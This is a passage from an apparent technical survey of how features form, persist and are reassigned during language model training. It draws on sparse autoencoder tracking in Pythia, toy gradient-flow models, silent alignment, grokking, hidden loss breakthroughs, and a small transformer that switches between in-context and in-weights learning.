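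Pythia-410M provides better evidence. Removing the long-lasting features did more damage than removing either comparison group, and the intervals are far apart. The difference from non-persistent roots also appeared in every repeat at this size. However, removing the leaves did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots, which contradicts the idea that features higher in the hierarchy matter more. Removing the long-lasting features did about twice as much damage as removing the leaves, compared with a reported 91 times as much in Pythia-160M, but the larger ratio has little meaning because the effect of removing leaves in that model was indistinguishable from zero. Nobody has reported the split by meaning for Pythia-410M, so encoding features could be responsible for much of the damage there too.

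Something about the SAE could also explain both a feature's persistence and how much ablating it harms the model's predictions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Features in the first group fired more than twice as often on average as those in the second. Removing features from the first group harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many from the second, a ratio chosen to compensate for the difference in frequency.

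A feature that appears in every SAE would also tend to last through a chain of separately trained SAEs. Removing it would hurt the model's performance whether the feature formed at step 1,000 or step 100,000. One could separate the two explanations by training several SAEs on the final checkpoint, keeping only the features that recur in all of them, and comparing how much ablation hurts performance for old and new features within that group.

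Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that fail to recur still occupy much the same subspace in each SAE. Two SAEs may divide the same region of activation space into different sets of directions. A death followed by a birth may therefore mean only that the next SAE divided a region differently, even though the model had kept that region. When the team repeated the SAE training on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred. This weakens the claim that a third of the long-lasting features existed at step 0, since another SAE at step 0 might not find them.

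### Continuing one autoencoder through training

SAE-Track trains SAEs in sequence, so features do not have to be matched between separate SAEs. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) started each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, and each later one needed only 5 to 15 million. A feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could follow entry 5,464, for example, from the first checkpoint to the last. They also applied the method to Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two Stanford CRFM models.

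This doesn't guarantee that an entry represents the same feature throughout. In a sample of 256 entries, Xu and colleagues found that some kept their meaning, some started as noise and gained a meaning, and some shifted from one meaning to another. A shift could reflect a change in the model, or the SAE could have reused the entry when its old feature became less useful for reconstruction. The team also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar overall trends, so the trends don't depend on early features filling the available entries first. This test doesn't verify the history of any single entry, however.

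To measure formation, the team took the 25 tokens in context that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training. They then measured how similar the model's activations on those 25 examples were at each earlier checkpoint $t$:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{Sim}}\big(A_i^t\big) - \overline{\text{Sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}\big)$$

$A_i^t$ is the set of activations on the examples, $A_{\text{random}}$ is a set from unrelated tokens, and $\overline{\text{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set. If the average similarity is 0.7 for the examples and 0.3 for the unrelated tokens, then $M$ is 0.4. This version of the measure uses only the final SAE, and only to choose the examples, so errors in the intermediate SAEs can't affect it.

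Token-level features, which fire mainly on one token such as "century", had high values from the start, as expected even in a random network. Concept-level features, which fire on different tokens with related meanings, such as "authentication" and "getRole()", had low values that rose gradually. Features for variants of one word, such as "utilized" and "utilizing", fell in between. The gradual rise for concept-level features is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that many features grow gradually.

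A high value at step 0 doesn't mean that the model already has the final feature. One entry fired on "firm" at step 0 regardless of its meaning, as in "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its strongest examples were all about companies. A low value can be misleading too. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed the same way, which pushed the random baseline close to 1 and $M$ close to zero for every feature. The measure also can't detect features that formed and then disappeared, because it starts from the finished model's features.

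### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction with its final direction throughout training. The cosine similarity was low or stable at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near its maximum. Many directions kept moving after the feature had acquired a stable meaning, as judged by people who read the examples on which it fired most strongly. These judgments are coarse, so a feature's firing pattern could have changed somewhat while its description stayed the same.

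Stecher and colleagues found a larger separation between firing pattern and direction. At step 1,000, the firing patterns of their long-lasting features already correlated strongly with the final ones, but the decoder directions were almost random relative to the final directions. Their method makes this result more likely, because they selected features whose firing patterns correlated at each comparison, without requiring similar directions. If they had matched features by decoder direction instead, the selected features would have had stable directions by construction, and any large changes would have been in the firing patterns.

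Part of the change in direction could also come from using separate SAEs, since two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint may assign different directions to features that fire on similar tokens. In the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues, directions just after step 1,000 already resembled the final ones. Matching features by firing pattern across two SAEs trained on the step 143,000 checkpoint, then comparing their directions, would show how much the directions differ when the model is the same.

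In SAE-Track, each SAE inherits the previous one's directions, which should understate drift rather than exaggerate it. The directions still moved, which makes it more credible that the drift is real. Two quite different methods therefore support the claim that directions keep changing after features become recognisable. The claim that the firing pattern is nearly final by step 1,000 rests mainly on Stecher and colleagues' selected set.

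To test whether the later directions matter, Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 decoder vectors of the long-lasting features into the final SAEs. This raised the loss by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features altogether. A wrong direction can do more harm than no direction, because it removes the expected signal and adds an unexpected one. If a feature should add a vector $s\,d$ but instead adds $s\,d'$, where $d$ and $d'$ have length 1, the squared error is

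$$\lVert s\,d - s\,d' \rVert^2 = 2s^2(1 - \cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions. Removing the feature gives an error of $s^2$, so the old direction causes a larger error whenever the cosine is below 0.5. At a cosine of 0.1, the error is 1.8 times as large.

The test shows that the finished model's later layers depend on the features pointing in their final directions. It doesn't show that the early directions were worse for the early model, whose own later layers may have read them well. All the features could even have rotated together, without changing how they relate to one another, while the layers that read them adjusted to match. To check this, one could find the single rotation that best aligns the activations of two checkpoints, then measure how much each feature's direction still differs after that rotation.

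Finding out when a model began to depend on these features requires ablating them in its checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and got different results. In Pythia-160M, ablating the features jointly did more damage as training went on, apart from a dip at step 120,000, so the features formed before the model fully depended on them, as with the German neuron. In Pythia-410M, the damage was already high early in training and stayed high.

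## Why a feature can exist before it is used

Any explanation of why features form before the model uses them must also allow for Pythia-410M, where the delay seems to have been short. There are four main candidate explanations, and different ones may be right for different features.

| Explanation | What early checkpoints should show | How later dependence should grow |
|---|---|---|
| The feature first served another purpose | Ablation already does some damage, by a different route | At any speed |
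| Random weights supplied it | A probe succeeds before training | At any speed |
| Its direction aligned before its size grew | A probe succeeds, but the feature contributes very little | Together with a fall in loss, often abruptly |
| Later layers gain too little from it | The feature is strong, but later layers barely respond | Slowly, without a plateau |

### An earlier purpose or a lucky start

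Quirke and colleagues attribute the early formation of the German detector, neuron L3N669, partly to single-word frequencies. If they are right, the model used L3N669 from the start to raise the probability of common German words, and the trigram predictors began using the same signal later. The gap is then between the neuron's first use and its second, and its early formation needs no special explanation, because gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss.

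This account predicts that the neuron affects the output directly before it does so through later layers. The weights fit this prediction because they favoured common German words throughout training. But ablating the neuron at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, so the direct effect was small, at least for this neuron alone. Quirke and colleagues calculated the boost to German words only for L3N669, not for the other 228 detectors, and they say they don't yet understand why context neurons form so early. The account also doesn't explain why the effect through later layers took so long to develop.

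An experiment could remove the detector's first purpose, which is to raise the probability of common German words on German text. One would train a small model with a fixed term added to its output that already does this, so a detector that did the same would reduce the loss very little. If detectors still formed at the usual point in training, their formation would need another explanation.

Random weights are a weaker explanation for this neuron. A probe can do a little better than chance on an untrained network, but L3N669 reached an F1 of 0.9 only by checkpoint 13, and most of the other detectors appeared around checkpoint 10, so the detectors must have formed mostly through training. Random weights explain the token-level features that crosscoders find at step 0 much better than they explain the emergent features, which have almost no norm at that step. They may still influence which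 neuron becomes the detector.

### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights shows why building a feature and adopting an existing one can follow different curves. Let $a$ be the strength of the part that detects a feature and $b$ the strength of the part that reads it. The input is $x$, the output is $abx$ and the target is $x$. If $x^2$ averages 1, the loss and its gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) are

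$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight. If both start at 0.01, both grow slowly at first. They stay equal, so their product $p = ab$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p), \qquad p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/p_0 - 1)\,e^{-2t}},$$

where $p_0 = 0.0001$ is the starting value. The product reaches one half at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9999 \approx 4.6$, after a long plateau.

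Now suppose the feature is already in place, with $a$ held at 1 and $b$ starting at 0. The equation becomes $db/dt = 1 - b$, so $b = 1 - e^{-t}$. It grows fastest at the start, with no initial plateau, and reaches one half at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Using the feature may reduce the loss by much less than this. If it reduces the loss by only a fraction $g$ as much, then $L = g(1-b)^2/2$, $b$ grows more slowly by the same factor, and it takes a time of $0.69/g$ to reach one half. With $g = 0.01$, that time is 69.

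| Time | Both parts start at 0.01 ($ab$) | Feature in place ($b$) | Feature in place, $g = 0.01$ ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If a feature is already at full strength, the model should therefore adopt it gradually, with a long delay only if using it brings a small benefit. A weak feature can also slow adoption. If $a$ is fixed at some strength $A$ instead of 1, the adoption time becomes $0.69/(gA^2)$, so a feature at a tenth of full strength takes a hundred times as long to adopt. A probe might not reveal the difference, because it can scale up a weak signal if the signal is clean.

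In the same equations, the time to reach one half falls from 4.6 to 2.3 when both starting values rise from 0.01 to 0.1. Chance differences in starting values could therefore easily determine which neuron comes to represent the feature.

In *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves*, Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) had earlier made the underlying argument that when a task needs several components at once, each receives only a weak gradient until the others are nearly right, so the loss plateaus and then drops. A task that depends on a single component has no such plateau. Singh and colleagues illustrated the sudden formation of induction heads with a product of three numbers, which works in the same way.

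The model gives a very rough estimate of how small the benefit of adopting the German neuron, L3N669, must have been. At equal benefit, adoption should take about 15% as long as formation (0.69 divided by 4.6). If the neuron formed in 3,000 steps, later layers should have adopted it in about 450. Adoption took 87,000 steps instead, which implies that its benefit was about 0.5% of the benefit that drove formation. If checkpoint 13 was step 13,000, the figure is about 2%. These estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they treat both periods as half-times and ignore the learning-rate warm-up.

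### What two weights leave out

The observed curve doesn't quite have the predicted shape. Checkpoint 20 came 7,000 steps after checkpoint 13, and checkpoint 100 came 87,000 steps after checkpoint 13, about 12 times as long. If dependence had begun at checkpoint 13 and grown fastest at the start, the effect of ablation could have risen from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to at most about 5% at checkpoint 100, but it rose to more than 10%.

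The model may have started using the neuron after checkpoint 13, or the neuron may have become more useful as its accuracy improved up to checkpoint 30. The loss function could also make the damage from ablating the neuron accelerate, even if the later layers' weights change at a steady rate. When a language model is confident of the right token, removing a small contribution to that token's score barely changes the loss, while removing a large one can raise it substantially.

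The model also treats the reader as a single weight. If the reader has two parts that both start at 0.01, the plateau returns and the time is again 4.6, even though the feature is ready. An attention head has to learn both where to attend and what to copy, so it could start using a ready feature suddenly. A working neuron that only has to add one more input, as the trigram predictors may have done, is more likely to start using the feature gradually.

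Adam, the optimiser used to train Pythia, divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradient size. If the gradient were small but perfectly steady, Adam would largely cancel the factor $g$, and a minor benefit would cause little delay. In practice, gradients from unrelated text in each batch add noise. If that noise dominates the running measure, the average update is again roughly proportional to $g$.

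Finally, the model cannot solve the task without the feature, whereas Pythia-70M already predicted the German trigrams without L3N669. The benefit $g$ would have to come from somewhere else, such as less interference on other text. One could estimate $g$ by taking an early checkpoint, training only the weights through which later layers read L3N669, and measuring how far the loss falls over all the text. Without an independent estimate of $g$, one can explain any delay after the fact by assuming that $g$ was small.

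### Directions that align before the loss falls

A feature can also form while its contribution is still too small to matter. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. The weights turn towards a direction useful for the task while they are still tiny, and most of their growth comes afterwards.

They derived the effect in a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, whose output is $f(x) = \mathbf{a}^\top W x$. The target is $s\,\beta \cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ is the strength of the signal. While the output is near zero, the weights follow

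$$\frac{d\mathbf{a}}{dt} \approx s\,W\beta, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} \approx s\,\mathbf{a}\beta^\top.$$

Only the part of $W$ along $\beta$ grows, and it grows exponentially. The other parts stay near their initial values and soon become negligible by comparison.

Suppose a single hidden unit has 100 inputs, one of which is the useful direction, and its input and output weights all start at 0.01. The cosine between its input weights and $\beta$ starts at 0.1. At $s = 1$, the cosine reaches about 0.9 by time 3, when the loss has fallen by only about 8%. The unit then responds mainly to the right feature but contributes less than 4% of the required output.

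Once the directions have aligned, the squared size of the output weights follows

$$u(t)^2 = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0^2}.$$

With $s = 1$ and a starting size of $u_0 = 0.01$, this is exactly the curve of $ab$ in the two-weight model, and it reaches one half at time 4.6. Starting at 0.0001 instead delays that point to 9.2. Alignment takes about $1/s$ regardless of the starting size, so smaller initial weights lengthen the gap.

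Atanasov and colleagues measured alignment in larger networks through the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')$, the dot product of the output's gradients at two inputs. It determines how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. Alignment is high when the kernel is larger for pairs of inputs with similar targets. In a two-layer nonlinear network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones, alignment settled at about time 50, before the loss and the kernel's overall size began to change at about 300. They saw signs of the same sequence in a residual network trained on 100 images with the Adam optimiser.

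Both experiments used whitened images, which are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. Without whitening, the weights first align with $\Sigma\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance, so directions with high variance pull them away from $\beta$. The weights then turn again as the loss falls, so the alignment is no longer silent. Text is far from whitened, since a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare.

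A network with several outputs meets a related obstacle. For every direction to align before the network learns any of them, the strongest signal $s_{\max}$ and the weakest $s_{\min}$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{s_{\min}} \ll \frac{1}{s_{\max}} \ln\frac{s_{\max}}{u_0^2}.$$

With $s_{\max} = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.01$, the right side is 9.2, so the weakest signal must be well above a ninth of the strongest. Features in language probably differ in usefulness by far more than a factor of nine. If so, rare features would still be aligning while the model was already learning common ones, although each feature might align before it grows.

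In networks with three or more layers, smaller initial weights lengthen alignment time and learning time by the same proportion, so the mathematical separation between the two disappears. But alignment still came first in the deep linear networks that Atanasov and colleagues simulated.

Silent alignment may explain the early firing patterns that Stecher and colleagues found in language models. A neuron's firing pattern depends on the direction of its input weights, which could settle while the neuron's output was still small. Silent alignment explains less well why the German circuit came together late, because dependence on L3N669 grew without any visible fall in the trigram loss. One could test whether it explains the neuron's first use by multiplying L3N669's change in activation between English and German by the length of its output vector at each checkpoint. For silent alignment to hold,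 this product must be very small when the F1 first passes 0.9.

### Dormant neurons and the timing of jumps

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the same idea into a procedure that predicts when each feature appears. It describes two-layer networks that start with very small weights and divides their neurons into dormant and active ones. Dormant neurons have almost no effect on the output. Each turns towards the direction in which it would best reduce the remaining error, and its usefulness there is its utility:

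$$U_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta),\, r(x)\rangle\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ with weights $\theta$, and $r(x)$ is the error left by the active neurons. A high utility means the neuron's output resembles this error. When a dormant neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active set, the active neurons adjust together, and the loss drops. The remaining dormant neurons then respond to the new, smaller error.

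The wait depends on a neuron's accumulated utility. At a learning rate of 1, neuron $i$ becomes active when

$$\int_0^t \kappa\, U_i(\bar\theta_i)\, ds = c_i, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} \ln\big(1/\lVert\theta_i(0)\rVert\big) & \kappa = 2 \\ \big(\lVert\theta_i(0)\rVert^{2-\kappa} - 1\big)/(\kappa - 2) & \kappa > 2 \end{cases}$$

where $\bar\theta_i$ is the neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\kappa$ is the number of weights multiplied together in its contribution. The two-weight model has $\kappa = 2$, a starting length of 0.014 and a utility of one half, which gives a waiting time of 4.3. The exact answer is 4.6, because the formula ignores the shrinking of the error as the output grows.

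A simplified attention head has $\kappa = 3$, because its contribution multiplies value, key and query weights. At a starting length of 0.01, the threshold $c_i$ is 4.6 for $\kappa = 2$ and 99 for $\kappa = 3$. Components with more multiplied parts can therefore stay negligibly small for much longer, even if they are already turning in the right direction.

A network also takes longer to learn something that benefits it less. Kunin and colleagues showed that in a network trained to add numbers on a circle, neurons learn the wave components of the target pattern from largest to smallest. Their lower bound on the wait for a component is proportional to $1/|\hat{x}|^3$, where $|\hat{x}|$ is the component's size. Halving the size makes the bound eight times as long if the dormant neurons start equally large. In a test with components of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them one after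 another in that order.

This picture could explain the surplus of early German detectors. Dormant neurons hardly affect one another, so many can align with the same useful direction before any of them contributes much. But it predicts that a neuron's influence begins with a sudden drop in loss, whereas later layers came to depend on L3N669 gradually. It may better describe the earlier jump near checkpoint 10, when detectors appeared and the loss fell.

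The proofs cover much simpler networks than Pythia. Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of multiplied weights, and only as the initial weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture the sequence and support it with simulations. The network they studied that is closest to a language model is an attention-only transformer without the softmax function that normally sets attention weights. They trained it to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Its heads learned one principal component of the input at a time, in order of variance, and the procedure predicted the drops in loss well.

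Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is that it covers only two-layer networks, and they note that real loss curves often show no visible steps. Pythia also differs from the networks in the theory in its loss function, its optimiser, its larger initial weights and its normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream. The theory may therefore not hold for transformers, but it gives researchers hypotheses to test, such as that weights settle on a direction before they grow and that useful features form first.

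### Grokking: a circuit that grows before test accuracy rises

Grokking provides an established case of a circuit that grows before it shows in behaviour. In grokking, a network fits its training examples quickly but starts to get new ones right only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. Every training step used the same 30% of all pairs of numbers, or about 3,800 pairs. The network soon answered these perfectly but did badly on the remaining pairs until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

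The team worked out the finished network's method. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles by trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum over five frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \quad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. A single frequency isn't enough, because an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998 at $k = 14$. At $k = 35$ the same answer gets −0.99, so summing the cosines separates it from the right answer.

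Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it at earlier training steps. They calculated a restricted loss, which keeps only the five frequencies to measure how well the circuit would do by itself, and an excluded loss, which removes only those five to measure how well the network does without the circuit. Both losses changed steadily before test accuracy jumped.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Before cleanup, memorised answers interfered with the new circuit's answers on unfamiliar pairs. Accuracy jumped during cleanup, when weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. The team saw no grokking without such regularisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one explanation of grokking, in which the memorising and generalising circuits compete and differ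 in efficiency under weight decay.

During circuit formation, the network's answers on training pairs came to depend on a different mechanism while its accuracy on them stayed at 100%. The German trigrams went through something similar, with stable predictions and a growing dependence on L3N669. The two-weight model can reproduce this if it has a second route to the answer, of strength $c$, and a penalty on large weights:

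$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b - c)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(b^2 + c^2)$$

If the old route starts at $c = 1$ and the new one at $b = 0$, their sum stays close to 1 while their difference shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The new route's strength is then about $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/2$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it reaches half its final value at time 69, and the output hardly changes throughout. The model can therefore slowly come to depend on the new route without any benefit to prediction, provided that splitting the output between the two routes lowers the penalty.

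It is unknown whether this happened in Pythia-70M. One test would be to train a small language model with and without weight decay. If weight decay is the cause, only the model trained with it should connect its German detector to the trigram predictors. If the connection forms because it reduces interference, it should form in both models. Grokking is an imperfect guide to pretraining because it relies on unusually strong weight decay and thousands of repetitions of a small data set, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Test accuracy in grokking also shows only when the model starts to answer new inputs correctly, which can be later than when it starts to use the circuit.

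### Gains that the average loss conceals

All these explanations rely on the loss to show whether a change was useful, and an average over many tokens can hide the answer. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements happen throughout training but vanish when researchers combine all examples into one curve. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in loss by example and by direction of movement in the model's weights. For example $x$ and direction $v$, the main term is

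$$\Delta L_{x,v} \approx \langle v, \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle v, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle,$$

to which they add a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $v$, and the second is how far training moved the weights that way. If movement along one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.10 and movement along another raises it by 0.09, the ordinary loss falls by only 0.01.

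The team first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, then grouped output digits whose losses changed at similar times. They wanted to see whether any group corresponded to carrying a 1 from the previous column.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
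|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each digit | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss divided by single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

A breakthrough counts as hidden here if it begins, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. The ordinary loss curves distinguished digits by their position in the answer, but not by carrying. The figure of 0.973 is for the purest of many groups, and splitting the loss along dozens of directions gives more chances to find a pure one. The team also excluded directions that didn't lower the average loss, and digits whose loss rose along a direction. The result is good evidence that an average can hide the learning of a skill, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

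When the analysis was repeated on a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, some groups had a clear grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along one direction, the losses for nouns that rename another noun moved opposite to those for similar-looking nouns, such as items in a list. The model can therefore get better at one kind of phrase and worse at another while its average loss hardly changes.

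Quirke and colleagues suspect that the German circuit reduces interference on other text. That gain could be hidden in the same way. Gradient descent on the average loss would form such a connection slowly, as the two-weight model predicts for a small $g$.

POLCA would be hard to apply to the existing Pythia checkpoints, which are usually 1,000 steps apart. That is probably too far for a formula based on local slopes. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their addition model every 20 steps, and they name the need for frequent checkpoints as one of the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models. It would be simpler to compare the loss on individual tokens with and without the connection between L3N669 and the trigram predictors, in many languages and at several checkpoints. The tokens whose loss is lower with the connection would show what the model gained from it, and the average reduction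 in loss over all text would estimate $g$.

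## Why early features are dropped or reassigned

A feature that helps the model only slightly is slow to come into use and should also be easy to lose. The gradient does little to preserve it, so other pressures can change the weights it depends on. A falling F1 score is not enough to identify which pressure caused the fall, but other measurements can distinguish the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the component does afterwards | What else should be visible |
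|---|---|---|
| A more useful feature claims limited capacity | Responds to something new that lowers the loss | Wider models lose fewer early features |
| Training removes duplicates | Falls silent, or later layers stop reading it | The remaining copies carry more of the signal |
| The feature moves into a direction shared by many neurons | Could do anything | A probe on the residual stream stays accurate |
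| Large updates at a high learning rate disturb it | Drifts without a clear new function | The timing follows the learning-rate schedule |
| The early function gives a later one a head start | Takes on a related function and keeps some connections | Blocking the early function delays the later one |

These causes can combine. For example, losing a duplicate feature barely affects the model's performance, so a new feature does the least damage when it replaces a duplicate.

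### Do duplicates get pruned?

A simple calculation suggests that weight decay alone would not remove the 229 German detectors in Pythia-70M, which look like surplus copies. In this calculation, a neuron contributes $ab$ to the output, where $a$ is its input weight and $b$ its output weight. The penalty $(a^2 + b^2)/2$ for contributing an amount $p$ is smallest when $a = b = \sqrt{p}$, where it equals $p$. One neuron contributing 1 therefore has the same penalty as two contributing 0.5 each. For a simplified attention head with three multiplied weights, the smallest penalty is $\tfrac{3}{2}p^{2/3}$, which gives 1.5 for one head and a total of 1.89 for two half-strength heads. Weight decay alone should thus merge duplicate heads but not duplicate neurons, unless each extra neuron has some other drawback, such as interference.

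The available measurements don't follow this pattern. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M. They measured the gap $G$, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms, and defined the necessity of a group of neurons as

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}.$$

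If ablation reduces the gap from 3 to 1.2, necessity is 60%. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction shifts when the group's activations are replaced with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite grammatical number. The team then estimated $k_{50}$, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject position that reaches 50% on both measures.

Agreement accuracy was high by step 2,000, but $k_{50}$ tended to keep falling until about halfway through training. In Pythia-1B, $k_{50}$ was 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 neurons were among the earlier 42. The decline wasn't steady, and $k_{50}$ was back up to 41 by step 50,000.

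$k_{50}$ can fall without any neuron being pruned. If 100 neurons contribute equally and their effects add up, 50 of them account for half the total, so $k_{50}$ is 50. If 20 of them triple in strength and the rest stay the same, $k_{50}$ falls to 30. Showing pruning would require evidence that the neurons that left the group also contributed less in absolute terms.

Attention heads may even gain duplicates. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that destroying an ability required removing one or two heads together in small or early models and three in large or late ones. This comparison mixes model size with training time, so it doesn't show which one caused the increase.

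A function can also move from one attention head to another. In the 14-million-parameter model studied in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), ablating one head in layer 3 impaired performance on ambiguous words early in pretraining, while ablating its neighbour did so later. Ablating both impaired performance more consistently throughout. Someone studying only the first head would have concluded that the model had lost the function. Yao and colleagues found a similar change in Pythia-1B, where two heads passed information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the verb early in training, and a third did so later. Some of the neurons that supplied this information stayed relevant throughout and switched to supplying the third head.

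### Large updates after warm-up

A high learning rate could dislodge a feature without anything replacing it. Suppose a weight is at a distance $w$ from its best value, the resulting loss is $gw^2/2$, and each gradient contains random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, the variance of $w$ settles near

$$\text{Var}(w) \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2g}.$$

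If one feature's benefit $g$ is a hundredth of another's, its weights fluctuate ten times as much. A lower learning rate reduces these fluctuations, so a feature lost in this way might recover late in training, when the rate decays. Pythia was trained with Adam, which rescales the updates, so the formula is only approximate there.

The timing of the German detectors' decline doesn't settle whether noise caused it, because Quirke and colleagues' checkpoint numbers can be read in two ways. If checkpoints 10 to 15 are steps 512 to 5,000, the detectors faded as the learning rate peaked at step 1,430. If they are steps 10,000 to 15,000, the detectors faded long after the peak. L3N669 kept improving in either case. That is consistent with noise if L3N669 was more useful than the other detectors, but it is also consistent with any of the other causes.

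The end of OLMo 2's training shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the learning rate in existing models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently the 1-billion-parameter version used the same components for a given task. As the learning rate decayed in the final stage, this consistency rose on a multiple-choice task about copying colours and fell on a task about identifying names. But that stage also introduced curated data, and accuracy on the colour task jumped from 38% to 98%, so the decay may not have caused either change.

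### A small transformer that changes strategy

The best causal evidence comes from a network small enough to retrain many times. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. As in their earlier clamping study, the network sees two labelled images of handwritten characters and has to label a third from the same class as one of them. This time, each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the task in two ways:

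- In-context learning (ICL) finds the earlier image that resembles the query and copies the label next to it.
- Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) relies on a link between class and label stored in the weights. It looks for the query's usual label among the two in the sequence and copies it, whichever image is next to it.

Ordinary training sequences can't distinguish these strategies, because both give the right answer. Singh and colleagues therefore used altered sequences.

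| Altered sequence | Answer under ICL | Answer under CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| Two arbitrary labels replace the usual ones | Correct | Chance |
| The right label appears, but no image matches the query | Chance | Correct |
| The two images exchange labels | The label now next to the matching image | The label learned in training |

ICL appeared first and dominated. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards CIWL, and then ICL faded. The final network chose correctly on 98.7% of sequences that contained the right label but no matching image. It relied almost entirely on having that label in the sequence, and without it, its accuracy over all 12,800 labels was 0.08%.

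ICL and CIWL share the second layer, whose heads attend from the query to a label and copy it to the output. The first layer determines which label they copy. For ICL, the first layer's heads attend from each label to the image before it, so the label's position carries information about that image. For CIWL, they attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads then turn the label into a typical representation of its class, but they couldn't verify this directly.

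To find out which layer caused the switch, the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints given the final second layer and readout largely kept their original behaviour, including their preference for ICL, at every point after the initial plateau. When the researchers froze the embedding and first layer at a checkpoint and let the rest develop as normal, the network's behaviour hardly changed from then on. The switch therefore happened in the first layer.

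### How one strategy helps and displaces the other

In-context learning (ICL) was hard to learn by itself. When labels were reassigned at random in every sequence, only ICL could work, and the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second layer and readout from the end of the original run, even though the original network was using context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) by then.

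Those weights might have been useful only because the original network had used ICL earlier. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve and used its second layer instead. Weights saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences allowed ICL to develop, but those saved earlier or later did not. The partly trained second layer was general enough to support either strategy, but it later became too specialised to support ICL.

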